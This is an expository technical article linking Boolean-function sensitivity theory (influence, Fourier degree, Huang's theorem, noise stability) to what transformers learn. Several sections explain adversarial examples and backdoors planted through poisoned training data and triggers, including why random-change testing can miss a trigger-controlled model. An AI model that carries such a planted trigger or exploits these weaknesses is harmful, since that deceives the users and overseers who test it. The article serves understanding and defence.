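# Input sensitivity, adversarial vulnerability and backdoors in transformers

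## Sensitivity, adversarial inputs and backdoors defined

A function is sensitive at an input if a small change to that input, such as flipping one bit or replacing one word, changes the output. Theoretical computer scientists have studied this property since the 1980s for functions on strings of bits. More recently, researchers have used it to describe transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The property has some practical interest because attackers can exploit these models in two ways. They can often cause a trained model to make an error by choosing which words of its input to change. They can also add a few examples to the training data that teach a model to give a chosen output whenever a particular word or phrase appears.

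Neither weakness fits easily with experimental findings about transformers in general. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads its input one item at a time) on the same bit strings, and the transformers learned functions that are less affected by single-bit changes. If most random changes don't alter a transformer's output, it is puzzling that a few chosen tokens can control it. The puzzle arises partly because "sensitivity" refers to several quantities, and a function can score very low on one of them and as high as possible on another.

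### Counting flips

A Boolean function f takes a string of n bits, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one of two values. Write x⊕i for the string x with its i-th bit flipped. The *sensitivity of f at x* is the number of single-bit flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i)

The *influence* of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output, when x is a uniformly random string:

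Infᵢ[f] = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i) ]

*Average sensitivity* is s(f, x) averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs. It equals the sum of the n influences, because both count the same pairs of an input and a bit, and so it also goes by the name of total influence:

I[f] = average of s(f, x) = Inf₁[f] + … + Infₙ[f]

*Maximum sensitivity*, ms(f), is the largest value of s(f, x) at any input.

Four functions on three bits show how these differ. FIRST returns the first bit. Majority returns whichever value occurs at least twice. PARITY indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd. AND returns 1 on 111 and 0 on every other input.

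| Function | Influence of each bit | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| PARITY | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AND | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 3 |

Majority has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111. At each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two agreeing bits changes the output, so the average sensitivity is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. AND has sensitivity 3 at 111, 1 at each of the three strings with two ones, and 0 at the remaining four, so its average is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75.

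AND therefore has the lowest average in the table and shares the highest maximum with PARITY. The gap between its average and maximum widens quickly with input length. On n bits the average sensitivity of AND is 2n/2ⁿ, which for twenty bits is about 0.00004, while its maximum sensitivity is 20. The average is low because one of the two outputs is rare. If α is the share of inputs that receive the rarer output, then the average sensitivity I[f] is at least 2α·log₂(1/α). O'Donnell and Tan (2012) give this bound in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* and note that AND attains it. With α = 1/8 the bound is 0.75. The bound approaches zero as α does, so a function may behave very differently on a small set of inputs with almost no increase in its average sensitivity.

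Papers on transformers use two variants of this definition. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide I[f] by n, which gives the probability that flipping one random bit of a random string changes the output. For PARITY, this probability is 1 at every length. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, need a definition for networks that return real numbers, so they replace the count of changed outputs with a quarter of the summed squared differences, ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x⊕i))². When the outputs are +1 and −1, each changed output adds exactly 1, so this sum equals the count.

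All of these averages give every bit string the same weight. Real text makes up a tiny and very uneven part of all possible strings of words, so an average over it may differ a good deal from an average over all strings. For text classifiers, the usual counterpart is *token-wise sensitivity*, the share of single-token perturbations that change a trained model's prediction.

### Degree and the Fourier expansion

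The algebra is simplest with each bit, and each output, written as +1 or −1. Every Boolean function then has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of bits, its *Fourier expansion*:

f(x) = Σ c(S) · ∏ xᵢ

The sum runs over all sets S of positions, the product runs over the positions i in S, and each c(S) is a fixed number. For three-bit majority, O'Donnell and Tan give

majority(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

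On the input (+1, +1, −1), for instance, the right-hand side is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should be. The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient, here 3. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so we can treat c(S)² as the share of the function that belongs to the set S, called the *Fourier weight* on S.

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains xᵢ and leaves the other products alone. Half the difference between f(x) and f(x⊕i) is therefore the part of the expansion whose sets contain i. That quantity is ±1 where the flip changes the output and 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is the influence of bit i, and its mean square is also the total weight of the sets that contain i. Adding up over all bits counts each set once for every bit in it:

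I[f] = Σ |S| · c(S)²

Average sensitivity is thus Fourier weight multiplied by degree and summed. For three-bit majority the three single bits carry weight ¼ each and the triple product carries the last ¼, which gives 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5, the same figure as the direct count. (O'Donnell and Tan's notes list the weights at degrees 1 and 3 as ½ and ½. That is a slip, as their own coefficients show.)

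The identity explains why researchers often treat "low sensitivity" and "low degree" as near-synonyms. If the average degree is I[f], at most a fraction ε of the weight lies above degree I[f]/ε. For example, a function with average sensitivity 2 has at most a tenth of its weight above degree 20, however long its inputs are. PARITY is the opposite extreme, since all its weight is on the product of all n bits, and it is notoriously hard for transformers to learn.

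### What low sensitivity implies

Weight near low degrees is a statement about most of a function. The degree itself depends on every last coefficient, and average sensitivity does not control it: AND on n bits has degree n, because the product of all its bits appears in the expansion with a minute coefficient. Maximum sensitivity does control it. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that for every Boolean function

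deg(f) ≤ ms(f)²

The degree is at most the square of the maximum sensitivity. This result settled a question that had been open for almost thirty years.

The proof starts by fixing the bits outside one largest product, which reduces the problem to a function f of degree n on n bits. The 2ⁿ inputs form the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit, and each corner is coloured by the sign of f multiplied by PARITY. Since PARITY changes along every edge, two neighbouring corners share a colour exactly when f differs between them. The sensitivity of f at a corner is therefore the number of its neighbours of the same colour. Because the product of all n bits has a non-zero coefficient, the colours do not split the cube evenly, so one colour covers more than half the corners. Gotsman and Linial had reduced the problem to such sets of corners in 1992. Huang proved that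 any set of more than half the corners contains one with at least √n neighbours in the set. He put plus and minus signs on the edges of the cube so that the resulting matrix has only √n and −√n as eigenvalues, half of each. A classical theorem then implies that the submatrix for any set of more than half the corners has an eigenvalue of at least √n, so some corner in the set must have at least that many neighbours in it.

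A corollary of Huang's theorem covers changes to several bits at once, which is closer to what many attackers do. *Block sensitivity* is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits in any one input such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the output. Huang's theorem and an earlier bound by Tal together imply that block sensitivity is at most ms(f)⁴. Huang writes s(f) for the maximum sensitivity and calls it "the sensitivity", whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues write s(f) for the average. Huang's theorem gives no bound for a model if only its average sensitivity is known.

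Friedgut's junta theorem is the main result that starts from the average. A *junta* is a function that depends on only a few of its input coordinates: FIRST is a junta on one coordinate however long the string. In the form that Kelman, Khot and colleagues, in *Theorems of KKL, Friedgut, and Talagrand via Random Restrictions and Log-Sobolev Inequality*, prove again by a new route, there is an absolute constant K such that for every Boolean f and every ε > 0 some function g satisfies

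Pr[ f(x) ≠ g(x) ] ≤ ε, where g depends on at most 2^(K·I[f]/ε) coordinates

A function with low average sensitivity agrees on nearly all inputs with a function of a limited number of coordinates. The theorem is strong because its bound does not depend on the length n. *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan, Kindler and colleagues, 2022) later weakened the condition, requiring only that the average of s(f, x)ᵖ stays constant for some power p between slightly above ½ and 1. Friedgut's theorem is the case p = 1.

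One limit of the theorem that matters for neural networks is its exponent. Even if K were 1, an average sensitivity of 2 and an error of one tenth would allow 2²⁰ coordinates, about a million, which is no restriction on a sentence of thirty words. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) points out that the bound is trivial once I[f] is a large multiple of log n, and no better proof can remove the exponential in general. Majority is a case where the conclusion is not useful. Its average sensitivity grows only like √n, but according to O'Donnell's standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014), no junta on a vanishing share of the coordinates comes within a tenth of it.

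The other limit is the ε, which is probably more serious for security. The theorem does not constrain f on the exceptional share of inputs. For example, AND on twenty bits differs from the constant function 0, a junta on no coordinates, on only one of about a million inputs, but an attacker would be interested in that input.

### Noise on every coordinate at once

Average sensitivity concerns one flip at a time. Typing errors, or a bad scan, may disturb many positions together, and *noise stability* is the measure for that case. Take a random string x and a number ρ between 0 and 1. Make a copy y by keeping each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with a fresh random bit, independently at each position. The fresh bit equals the old one half the time, so each bit of y differs from x with probability (1 − ρ)/2. O'Donnell calls such a pair ρ-correlated. With outputs of ±1, the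 noise stability of f is

Stabᵨ[f] = average of f(x)·f(y) = 2·Pr[ f(x) = f(y) ] − 1 = Σ ρ^|S| · c(S)²

In the last expression, noise shrinks the contribution of each product by one factor of ρ for every bit in it. At ρ = 0.8 each bit flips with probability one tenth. Three-bit majority then has stability ¾(0.8) + ¼(0.8)³ = 0.728, so its output is unchanged 86.4 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures are 90 per cent for FIRST, 75.6 per cent for PARITY and 93.2 per cent for AND. On twenty bits the output of PARITY is unchanged 50.6 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

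Average sensitivity and noise stability agree when the noise is slight. If each bit flips with a very small probability δ, the chance that the output changes is about δ·I[f]. With heavier noise the two measures can rank functions differently, because average sensitivity weights a product of input bits in proportion to the number of bits in it, whereas the weight in noise stability shrinks exponentially with that number. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) argues that noise stability describes trained transformers better, and uses a version that adds Gaussian noise to real-valued inputs. Noise stability is still an average over random noise, though, and of the four functions, AND scores highest on it.

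### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In experiments on Boolean functions, each bit is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its *embedding*. In the design that Hahn and Rofin analyse, it also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the model computes its output from the vector at one position or from the average across all positions.

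*Attention* is the step in which positions exchange information. For each pair of positions i and j the layer computes a score aᵢⱼ from their two vectors, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of j for i = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

Position i receives the average of all the vectors, including its own, under these weights and after a linear transformation. If all scores are equal in a text of 100 tokens, each token contributes one hundredth, and changing any one token has little effect. If one token's score exceeds each of the others by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99), that token receives half of the total weight. Attention can therefore dilute a token or let it dominate, depending on the scores set by training.

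*Layer normalisation* rescales each vector. It subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their spread:

LayerNorm(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(variance(y) + η)

Here η is zero or a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the entries of y are nearly equal, the division magnifies their remaining differences, by a factor of a hundred if the spread is 0.01 and η = 0. This lets a transformer recover a signal that attention has diluted. Each layer also contains a small ordinary neural network that processes every position separately.

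### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An *adversarial example* is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that the model errs. Suppose the model f answers an input x correctly, so f(x) = t(x), where t(x) is the correct answer. A slightly altered version x′ with the same correct answer is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ t(x′). In text, the change may be one replaced word or a short added phrase.

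A model can be sensitive without being vulnerable in this sense. A network that computed PARITY without error would have the greatest possible sensitivity at every input but no adversarial examples, because flipping any bit also changes the correct answer. A model is vulnerable when a small edit changes its output but not the correct answer. For example, replacing "movie" with "film" leaves a favourable review favourable, so a classifier should not change its prediction.

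A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger is a token, phrase or other property of the input. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's intended output appears. For attacks without a backdoor, it is the share of attacked inputs on which that output appears. *Near-trigger accuracy* measures the backdoor's precision as the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which it stays inactive.

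Attackers commonly implant backdoors through *poisoned examples*, which are training examples they have inserted or altered. A typical poisoned example pairs an input containing the trigger with the output the attacker wants. An attacker who controls the training run or the finished parameters can also implant a backdoor directly.

An attacker who targets a finished model cannot change the function f, so they must search near an input for a point where f gives a wrong output. Whether such a point exists depends on what training happened to produce. Poisoning the training data changes f itself. The attacker picks the trigger in advance and needs no search once the model is in use, but relies on the training procedure to learn the association from the examples supplied. A tendency to learn functions of low average sensitivity could in principle affect either attack. It might leave fewer weak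 points to find in a finished model, and it might make a planted association harder to learn.

### Random, worst-case and trigger-specific changes

A hypothetical classifier labels reviews of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, as positive or negative. One rare token makes the label "positive" wherever it appears, and no other single-token replacement changes the label. A negative review without the rare token has 20 × 49,999 possible single-token replacements, just under a million, and exactly 20 of them change the label.

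A *random change* replaces the token at a random position with a random new token. On such a review, it alters the verdict about once in 50,000 attempts, so a test of a few thousand random replacements will most likely find no change and make the model look very robust. Average sensitivity, token-wise sensitivity estimated by random sampling, and noise stability all measure the effect of random changes.

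A *worst-case change* is the most damaging one available at a given input. Here it always succeeds, because every negative review has 20 effective replacements and one is enough, but the attacker has to search for it. In the Boolean setting, a successful change exists when s(f, x) ≥ 1 at the input under attack, which is possible even if the average sensitivity is close to zero. A replacement that works on one review may not work on any other.

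A *trigger-specific change* puts the same token into every input. Its measure is the share of inputs whose output it changes, which for the invented classifier is 100 per cent of the negative reviews. Influence is the closest Boolean quantity because it also concerns one named coordinate. But influence averages over flips in both directions on random strings, and a bit has only one alternative value, whereas a token has 49,999. An attacker has to search the same million replacements unless they already know the token.

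## Transformers and recurrent networks trained on Boolean functions

LSTMs learn PARITY easily and match or beat transformers on many other artificial tasks, yet transformers have replaced them in most language processing. Bhattamishra and colleagues asked whether a bias towards simple functions might help explain this. They measured simplicity by average sensitivity divided by string length, which is about 1/2 for a random function.

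### Networks with random parameters

A network with fixed parameters computes some Boolean function, so drawing the parameters at random also draws a function. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each combination of depth, width and other settings, mostly for strings of 20 bits, and estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings. With parameters drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' sensitivities clustered at very low values. The LSTMs were much more sensitive, though less so than random functions. Normally distributed parameters with a standard deviation of 10 produced the same pattern.

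The contrast is weaker under ordinary training conditions. Practitioners usually scale the initial weights to the width of the network, a scheme called Xavier initialisation. With this scheme, both architectures started with low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower.

Among ten million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed PARITY on five bits, while none of ten million random transformers did. Choosing uniformly at random from the 2³² Boolean functions on five bits would produce PARITY less than once in two billion draws.

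Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, found the same bias with smaller parameters and longer strings. They drew 500 transformers under each of four initialisation schemes and recorded sensitivity at individual 100-bit strings, whereas the earlier work had recorded only an average. Sensitivity was 0 or close to 0 at the great majority of strings. They did not test LSTMs.

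A bias among random networks may carry over to trained ones. If training consisted of drawing random parameters until the network fitted every training example, the chance of ending at a particular function that fits them would be proportional to how often random parameters produce it. Nobody trains networks this way, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that gradient training ends at roughly the same distribution of functions across a range of architectures. They also tested directly whether the bias carries over.

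### Fitting labels that have no pattern

The researchers generated datasets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings and labelled each string 0 or 1 with equal probability. They trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size on these datasets until the training error reached zero. They used 20 datasets, with 100 runs of each architecture, to track sensitivity during training, and trained 100 models on each of 15 datasets to compare the finished networks. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers consistently ended with functions of lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did.

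Two networks can agree on all 1,000 training strings and still differ this much because there are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, about a trillion. Two random 40-bit strings typically differ in about 20 places, so the training set almost certainly contains no two strings one flip apart and doesn't show the effect of any single flip. One function that fits the data returns 0 everywhere except on the roughly 500 training strings labeled 1. Its average sensitivity, before division by length, is about 0.00000004. Another is PARITY with corrections on the roughly 500 training strings it mislabels, and its average sensitivity is almost exactly 40. The training labels don't determine where between these extremes a real network ends up.

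Like AND, the first of these functions has a tiny average sensitivity but the highest possible sensitivity at a few inputs, which in this case are training examples.

A low average sensitivity can also mean that a network has learned nothing. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 randomly labelled strings of 40 bits, some configurations could not fit the labels, and those models' sensitivities clustered around 0. The earlier comparison required zero training error, so this cannot explain the transformers' lower scores there.

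### Two sentiment datasets

Bhattamishra and colleagues repeated the measurement on film reviews from two standard collections, SST (67,349 training examples) and IMDB (22,156, after they removed long reviews). To measure a form of token-wise sensitivity, they replaced each word ten times with a random word from the vocabulary and counted how often the predicted label changed. They also measured the shift in the output probabilities and the effect of adding random noise to the word embeddings.

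Sensitivity again rose during training in both architectures, but this time the transformers did not end lower than the LSTMs. The paper lists this among the results that count against its hypothesis. Random labels on random bits barely constrain a network's outputs between training examples. Sentiment labels depend on the words, so they may constrain the networks more and reduce the difference between architectures, though the paper does not test this.

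Among models trained on SST, higher sensitivity to word replacement correlated with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, had lower sensitivity and better test accuracy than models trained from scratch, and its pretraining could explain both differences.

### Sparse functions and wrong labels

The architectures differed most clearly on functions of a few bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. When the target was PARITY over all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalised well, while the transformers struggled even to fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin explain this failure through the shape of the loss landscape. When the target was the parity of only four of the bits, the transformers predicted new strings correctly, while the LSTMs reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training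 data but stayed near chance level, 50 per cent, on new strings.

A smaller experiment combined both targets in one dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits. The label was the parity of the whole string if the first bit was 1, and the parity of four particular bits otherwise.

| Accuracy | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 75% | 100% |
| New strings, full parity | 50% | near 100% |
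| New strings, four-bit parity | near 100% | 50% |

The transformer and the LSTM each learned the half that the other could not. The LSTM also memorised the half it failed to learn, but the transformer did not memorise the half it failed on.

The same contrast appeared when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training strings. With 5 to 20 per cent of the labels wrong, transformers still learned four-bit parity perfectly. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, so they had not fitted the wrong ones, although some began to after much longer training. The transformers also generalised perfectly on ten random functions that each depended on five of 50 input bits, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The LSTMs fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and stayed below 75 per cent accuracy on new strings. They also learned functions far more sensitive than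 the target, while the transformers matched its sensitivity.

A bias towards low sensitivity should help here, because a function of k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k however long the string is. Four-bit parity has an average sensitivity of 4, while a function that fits the training strings and is random elsewhere has about 20. A learner that prefers low sensitivity therefore discards nearly all of the wrong candidates. There are about six billion functions of at most four of the 40 bits, so a learner that considered only these could in principle identify the right one from a few hundred correctly labelled examples.

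Average sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, though. The function that returns 0 everywhere except on the training strings labelled 1 fits the data as well as the target does, and its average sensitivity is close to 0 instead of 4. A learner that used only average sensitivity to choose between functions that fit the data would pick this one, which is useless on new strings because it labels them all 0. Something else in the architecture or the training procedure must keep transformers from learning such lookup tables. Bhattamishra and colleagues deny that the low-sensitivity bias directly explains the success on sparse functions, and they say it is unclear why LSTMs overfit.

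Attention may be part of the answer, since it gives a transformer direct access to any position. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, prove such an advantage for a task in which each output depends on q tokens whose positions are given in the input. A one-layer transformer with at least q attention heads can learn the task from a number of examples that hardly depends on input length, while a recurrent network needs a number that grows as a power of the length. The theorem does not apply directly to the Boolean experiments, where the positions are fixed and the network has to discover them.

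The transformers' advantage also had limits. They failed on the parity of five bits out of 100, and with only 1,000 training examples they overfitted four-bit parity in every run. When Bhattamishra and colleagues varied the input length by inserting meaningless symbols, the two architectures performed about equally well.

### Noise in the inputs

If every training label has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, the correct label is still the more probable one for every string, so a learner that ignores the exceptions learns the target function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) added noise to the inputs instead. They drew a random string X, computed its label f(X), and then flipped each bit of X with probability p to get a noisy string Z. They trained the network on pairs of Z and f(X), then tested it on clean strings to see whether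 it had learned f.

The best possible predictor for the noisy data returns whichever label is more probable given the noisy string. With labels of ±1 it is

f\*(z) = sign( average of f(x) over all strings x, weighted by the probability that x was the original of z )

On three-bit AND with p = 1/4, for example, a noisy 111 was originally 111 with probability (3/4)³, or 42 per cent. The better guess for 111 is therefore 0, as it is for every other input, so f\* is always 0. It errs on 12.5 per cent of noisy examples, while AND errs on 14.5 per cent, so a network that minimises its error on the noisy data learns f\* instead of AND.

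The Fourier expansion shows why f\* tends to be simpler than f. Averaging over the possible originals multiplies each coefficient c(S) by (1 − 2p)^|S|, which shrinks most the products that add most to average sensitivity. For a random function f on n bits, with n large, Peters and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of f\* is on average about

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

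The average for f itself is n/2. The formula gives 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.24n at p = 0.3. These are averages, and the paper includes a six-bit function for which f\* is more sensitive than f. Such cases appear to be rare, as the researchers found none among all functions of up to four bits or among several million random functions of five to eight bits.

Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are special because the best way to predict either function's value from noisy bits is to apply the function to those bits. If noise flips each bit independently with probability p, the parity of k bits is unchanged whenever an even number of them flip. This happens with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ), which is more than one half when p is below one half. Transformers did well on these targets. Peters and colleagues trained 300 networks of each architecture at each noise level on majorities of three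 or five bits, with 2,000 examples. At modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM. Earlier experiments on Boolean functions relied heavily on parities and majorities, which makes transformers look more robust to this kind of noise than they generally are.

To test more typical targets, the researchers drew 3,200 random juntas on 10-bit strings, most depending on five to seven bits, with flip probabilities between 0 and 0.3. They trained a transformer on 5,000 noisy examples of each. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings and overfitted little. On clean strings, they succeeded only where f and f\* had nearly the same sensitivity and nearly the same error on noisy data. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the failures, because the researchers had chosen settings with which at least 70 per cent of networks learned the target from clean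 data.

These runs do not isolate the effect of the bias, because any method that minimises error on noisy data will move towards f\* when f\* has a clearly lower error, whether or not the method favours simple functions. Peters and colleagues therefore searched for a target on which f and f\* have almost the same error but different sensitivities. The function they chose depends on eight bits of a 14-bit string and returns 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are ones. With p set to 0.2, the best predictor f\* also returns 1 when exactly two are ones. Direct calculation gives average sensitivities of 3.5 for f and 2.625 for f\*, and accuracies on noisy data of 62.0 and 62.4 per cent. The two functions therefore fit the training data almost equally well, but a network that learns f\* mislabels 11 per cent of clean strings.

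The transformers erred by moving towards f\*, a simpler rule that fit the noisy data. The LSTMs learned neither function, nor any other general rule. They ended up close to a lookup table of the training examples, including the noise, and did no better on new strings than such a table would.

Peters and colleagues then added a term −λI to the training loss, where I is the network's estimated average sensitivity. This term lowers the loss for more sensitive functions, although the abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on high sensitivity. For a narrow range of λ, the transformers learned f. This is the best evidence that the bias caused the failure, but it comes from a single constructed function. The same term did not help on a majority of four bits, where f\* was much more accurate than f on the noisy data.

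All of these experiments used random changes and did not search for the flips that would do the most damage at a given input. Peters and colleagues, for example, added noise that was equally likely to affect any bit. A model with low average sensitivity can still be highly sensitive at particular inputs. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that perfectly learned the majority function on 100 bits. Majority has an average sensitivity of about 8 at this length, but on the 16 per cent of strings that are balanced or have one extra 1, about half of all single-bit flips change the answer.

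## The theorem on why PARITY is hard for transformers

Transformers can compute PARITY, despite the failure on 40-bit inputs. Early theory suggested otherwise, but later work showed that suitable parameters exist and that training often fails to find them. The best current explanation for this training failure is a theorem about average sensitivity.

### What transformers can compute

Evaluating a chain of negations requires computing PARITY. Repeating "it is not true that" before a clause reverses the clause's truth value if the phrase appears an odd number of times and preserves it if the number is even. Partly for this reason, Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used PARITY to test what transformers can compute. Hahn's strongest result concerns *hard attention*, a simplified design in which each position receives information only from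 the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the input bits so that they receive nearly all of the attention. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the input. On a long enough string, flipping one of these remaining bits therefore changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must make mistakes.

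Real transformers use the softmax, which gives every position some weight. For these, Hahn proved a weaker limit, that flipping one bit in a string of n bits changes the output by at most a constant times 1/n. If attention scores can't exceed some fixed size, no position's weight can exceed a constant times 1/n. A changed token then passes on only about 1/n of its change to any other position, and a fixed number of layers multiplies this by another constant. Such a transformer could still classify every string correctly, but its outputs for odd and even strings would move closer together as the strings got longer, and the probability it gave the correct answer would approach one half.

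Hahn noted that this bound extends an earlier theoretical guarantee of robustness to adversarial inputs. The bound probably offers little protection in practice, because its constant grows exponentially with the size of the attention parameters. It also assumes that every operation within a position has a bounded rate of change, which isn't true of layer normalisation when η, the small constant in its denominator, is zero.

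Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used that gap. They wrote down by hand a two-layer transformer that computes PARITY at every length. Let k be the number of ones and n the number of positions, including an extra token at the start, numbered 0. The first attention layer weights all positions equally, which gives each position the values k/n and 1/n. The small network at position i then computes

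[ max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) ] / n

This equals 1/n at position k, where k is the number of ones, and 0 everywhere else. The second attention layer has two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions, and the model subtracts one head's output from the other's. The difference s is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For even n, s is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly each head favours its positions. With n = 100 and c = 1, the size of s is about 0.00015, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. The hand-built model was always right in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the probability it gave the correct answer fell towards 0.5 as the strings got longer, as Hahn's bound requires.

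Layer normalisation with η = 0 can stop confidence from falling as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that produces the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0) and then normalises it. If the vector has d entries, its variance is 2s²/d. When η = 0, dividing by the standard deviation turns the first entry into ±√(d/2), however small s was, and the output layer can scale this up to any desired confidence. When η is above zero, as in every implementation they knew of, normalisation can magnify s only by a limited factor, so confidence still falls with length.

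Training did not find such a solution in the experiments, and a small change to one particular parameter of the hand-built model greatly increased its loss.

### Why these results do not explain the difficulty

PARITY is easy to express using functions that transformers learn well. A one counts as "late" if more than half of all the ones in the string come at or before it. The number of ones is odd exactly when more than half of them are late, so PARITY can be computed as one majority vote inside another. Hahn and Rofin use this construction to show that several standard theoretical models of transformers can represent PARITY simply, so those models don't predict any difficulty.

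Hahn's 1/n bound errs in the opposite direction. It applies to FIRST as much as to PARITY, since changing the first bit changes the correct answer, but transformers learn FIRST readily. They can learn it by giving the first position a high attention score. A score 4.6 above the others gives that position half the attention at 100 positions but only 9 per cent at 1,000, which may be why Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on short strings could fail at FIRST on longer ones. They corrected this by multiplying all attention scores by log n. A lead of 1 then becomes log n, which keeps the first bit's share of the attention above one half at every length.

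A satisfactory explanation has to separate PARITY from both majority and FIRST. Average sensitivity separates them, since it is n for PARITY, about 0.8√n for majority and 1 for FIRST. The nested vote fits this pattern, because each of its two majorities contributes a factor of about √n, which gives about n in total.

### Layer-normalisation blowup

Hahn and Rofin begin with the amount of magnification that a sensitive function needs. In each layer they take the largest value of layer normalisation's scaling factor, 1/√(variance + η), at any position, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results across layers. The product is Blowup(x), which measures how much layer normalisation can magnify a small difference on its way to the output. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer that computes f, their Corollary 5 gives

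C · (average of Blowup(x)² over all x) ≥ I[f] / √(n log n) − H/n

Here C grows exponentially with the size of the attention parameters above the first layer and polynomially with the size of the rest. The last term soon becomes negligible. If average sensitivity grows faster than √(n log n), a transformer therefore needs larger weights or larger blowup as its inputs get longer.

For PARITY the right-hand side is about √(n/log n), which is 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits. It stays bounded for majority, FIRST and MEAN. MEAN returns the average of the bits, counted as ±1, and has an average sensitivity of 1/n. The attention scores of the first layer don't count towards C, so multiplying them by log n helps with FIRST without increasing C, but it doesn't help with PARITY.

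The main new step in the proof shows that, in that first layer, the effects of all n single-bit flips on one position's attention weights add up to at most a constant multiple of log n for almost every random string, however large the scores are. The all-zeros string can be an exception. If each 1 has a score of log n and each 0 a score of −log n, flipping any bit of that string to 1 gives it nearly all the attention, so the effects add up to about n. Most random strings contain many 1s, which share the attention and limit the effect of each flip.

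Theorem 4, a version of the bound for individual strings, therefore exempts up to a fraction H/n² of strings. For the rest, high sensitivity requires high blowup at the string or at its neighbours, the strings one flip away. Majority's average sensitivity doesn't require any blowup, but its nearly balanced strings are highly sensitive and too common to all be exempt, so the blowup near most of them must grow roughly like the fourth root of n.

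With two heads and 100 bits, the exemption covers one string in 5,000, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ strings. AND on 100 bits is sensitive at only 101 strings, far fewer than the exemption allows. The bound therefore does not limit how sensitive a transformer can be at a few chosen inputs.

### From input sensitivity to sharp minima

Theorem 6 concerns *sharpness*, the amount by which small changes to the parameters change the output. Hahn and Rofin add a random vector Δ of length r to the parameters θ and average the squared change in the transformer's output T over all strings and all directions of Δ:

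sharpness = average of ( T(θ + Δ, x) − T(θ, x) )²

If the original transformer computes a function exactly, this is the mean squared error of the altered one. The theorem applies when the width d of the vectors is more than 12 times the number of layers L, as it is in typical language models. For a transformer with outputs of ±1, as n grows without limit and r then shrinks towards zero,

sharpness ≥ limit of I[f]/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with d)

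For outputs anywhere between −1 and 1, the first term on the right is half as large.

The proof relies on large blowups being rare, since a blowup is large only when a vector has nearly equal entries. A random change to the parameters shifts that vector in a random direction, and in a high-dimensional space the shifted vector rarely has nearly equal entries. After the change, the blowup is very likely at most about n^(3L/d) for the string and all its neighbours. By the bound for individual strings, sensitivity is then at most a constant times n^(6L/d + ½)·√(log n). The exponent of n is below 1 when d is greater than 12L, so average sensitivity divided by n falls to zero as n grows.

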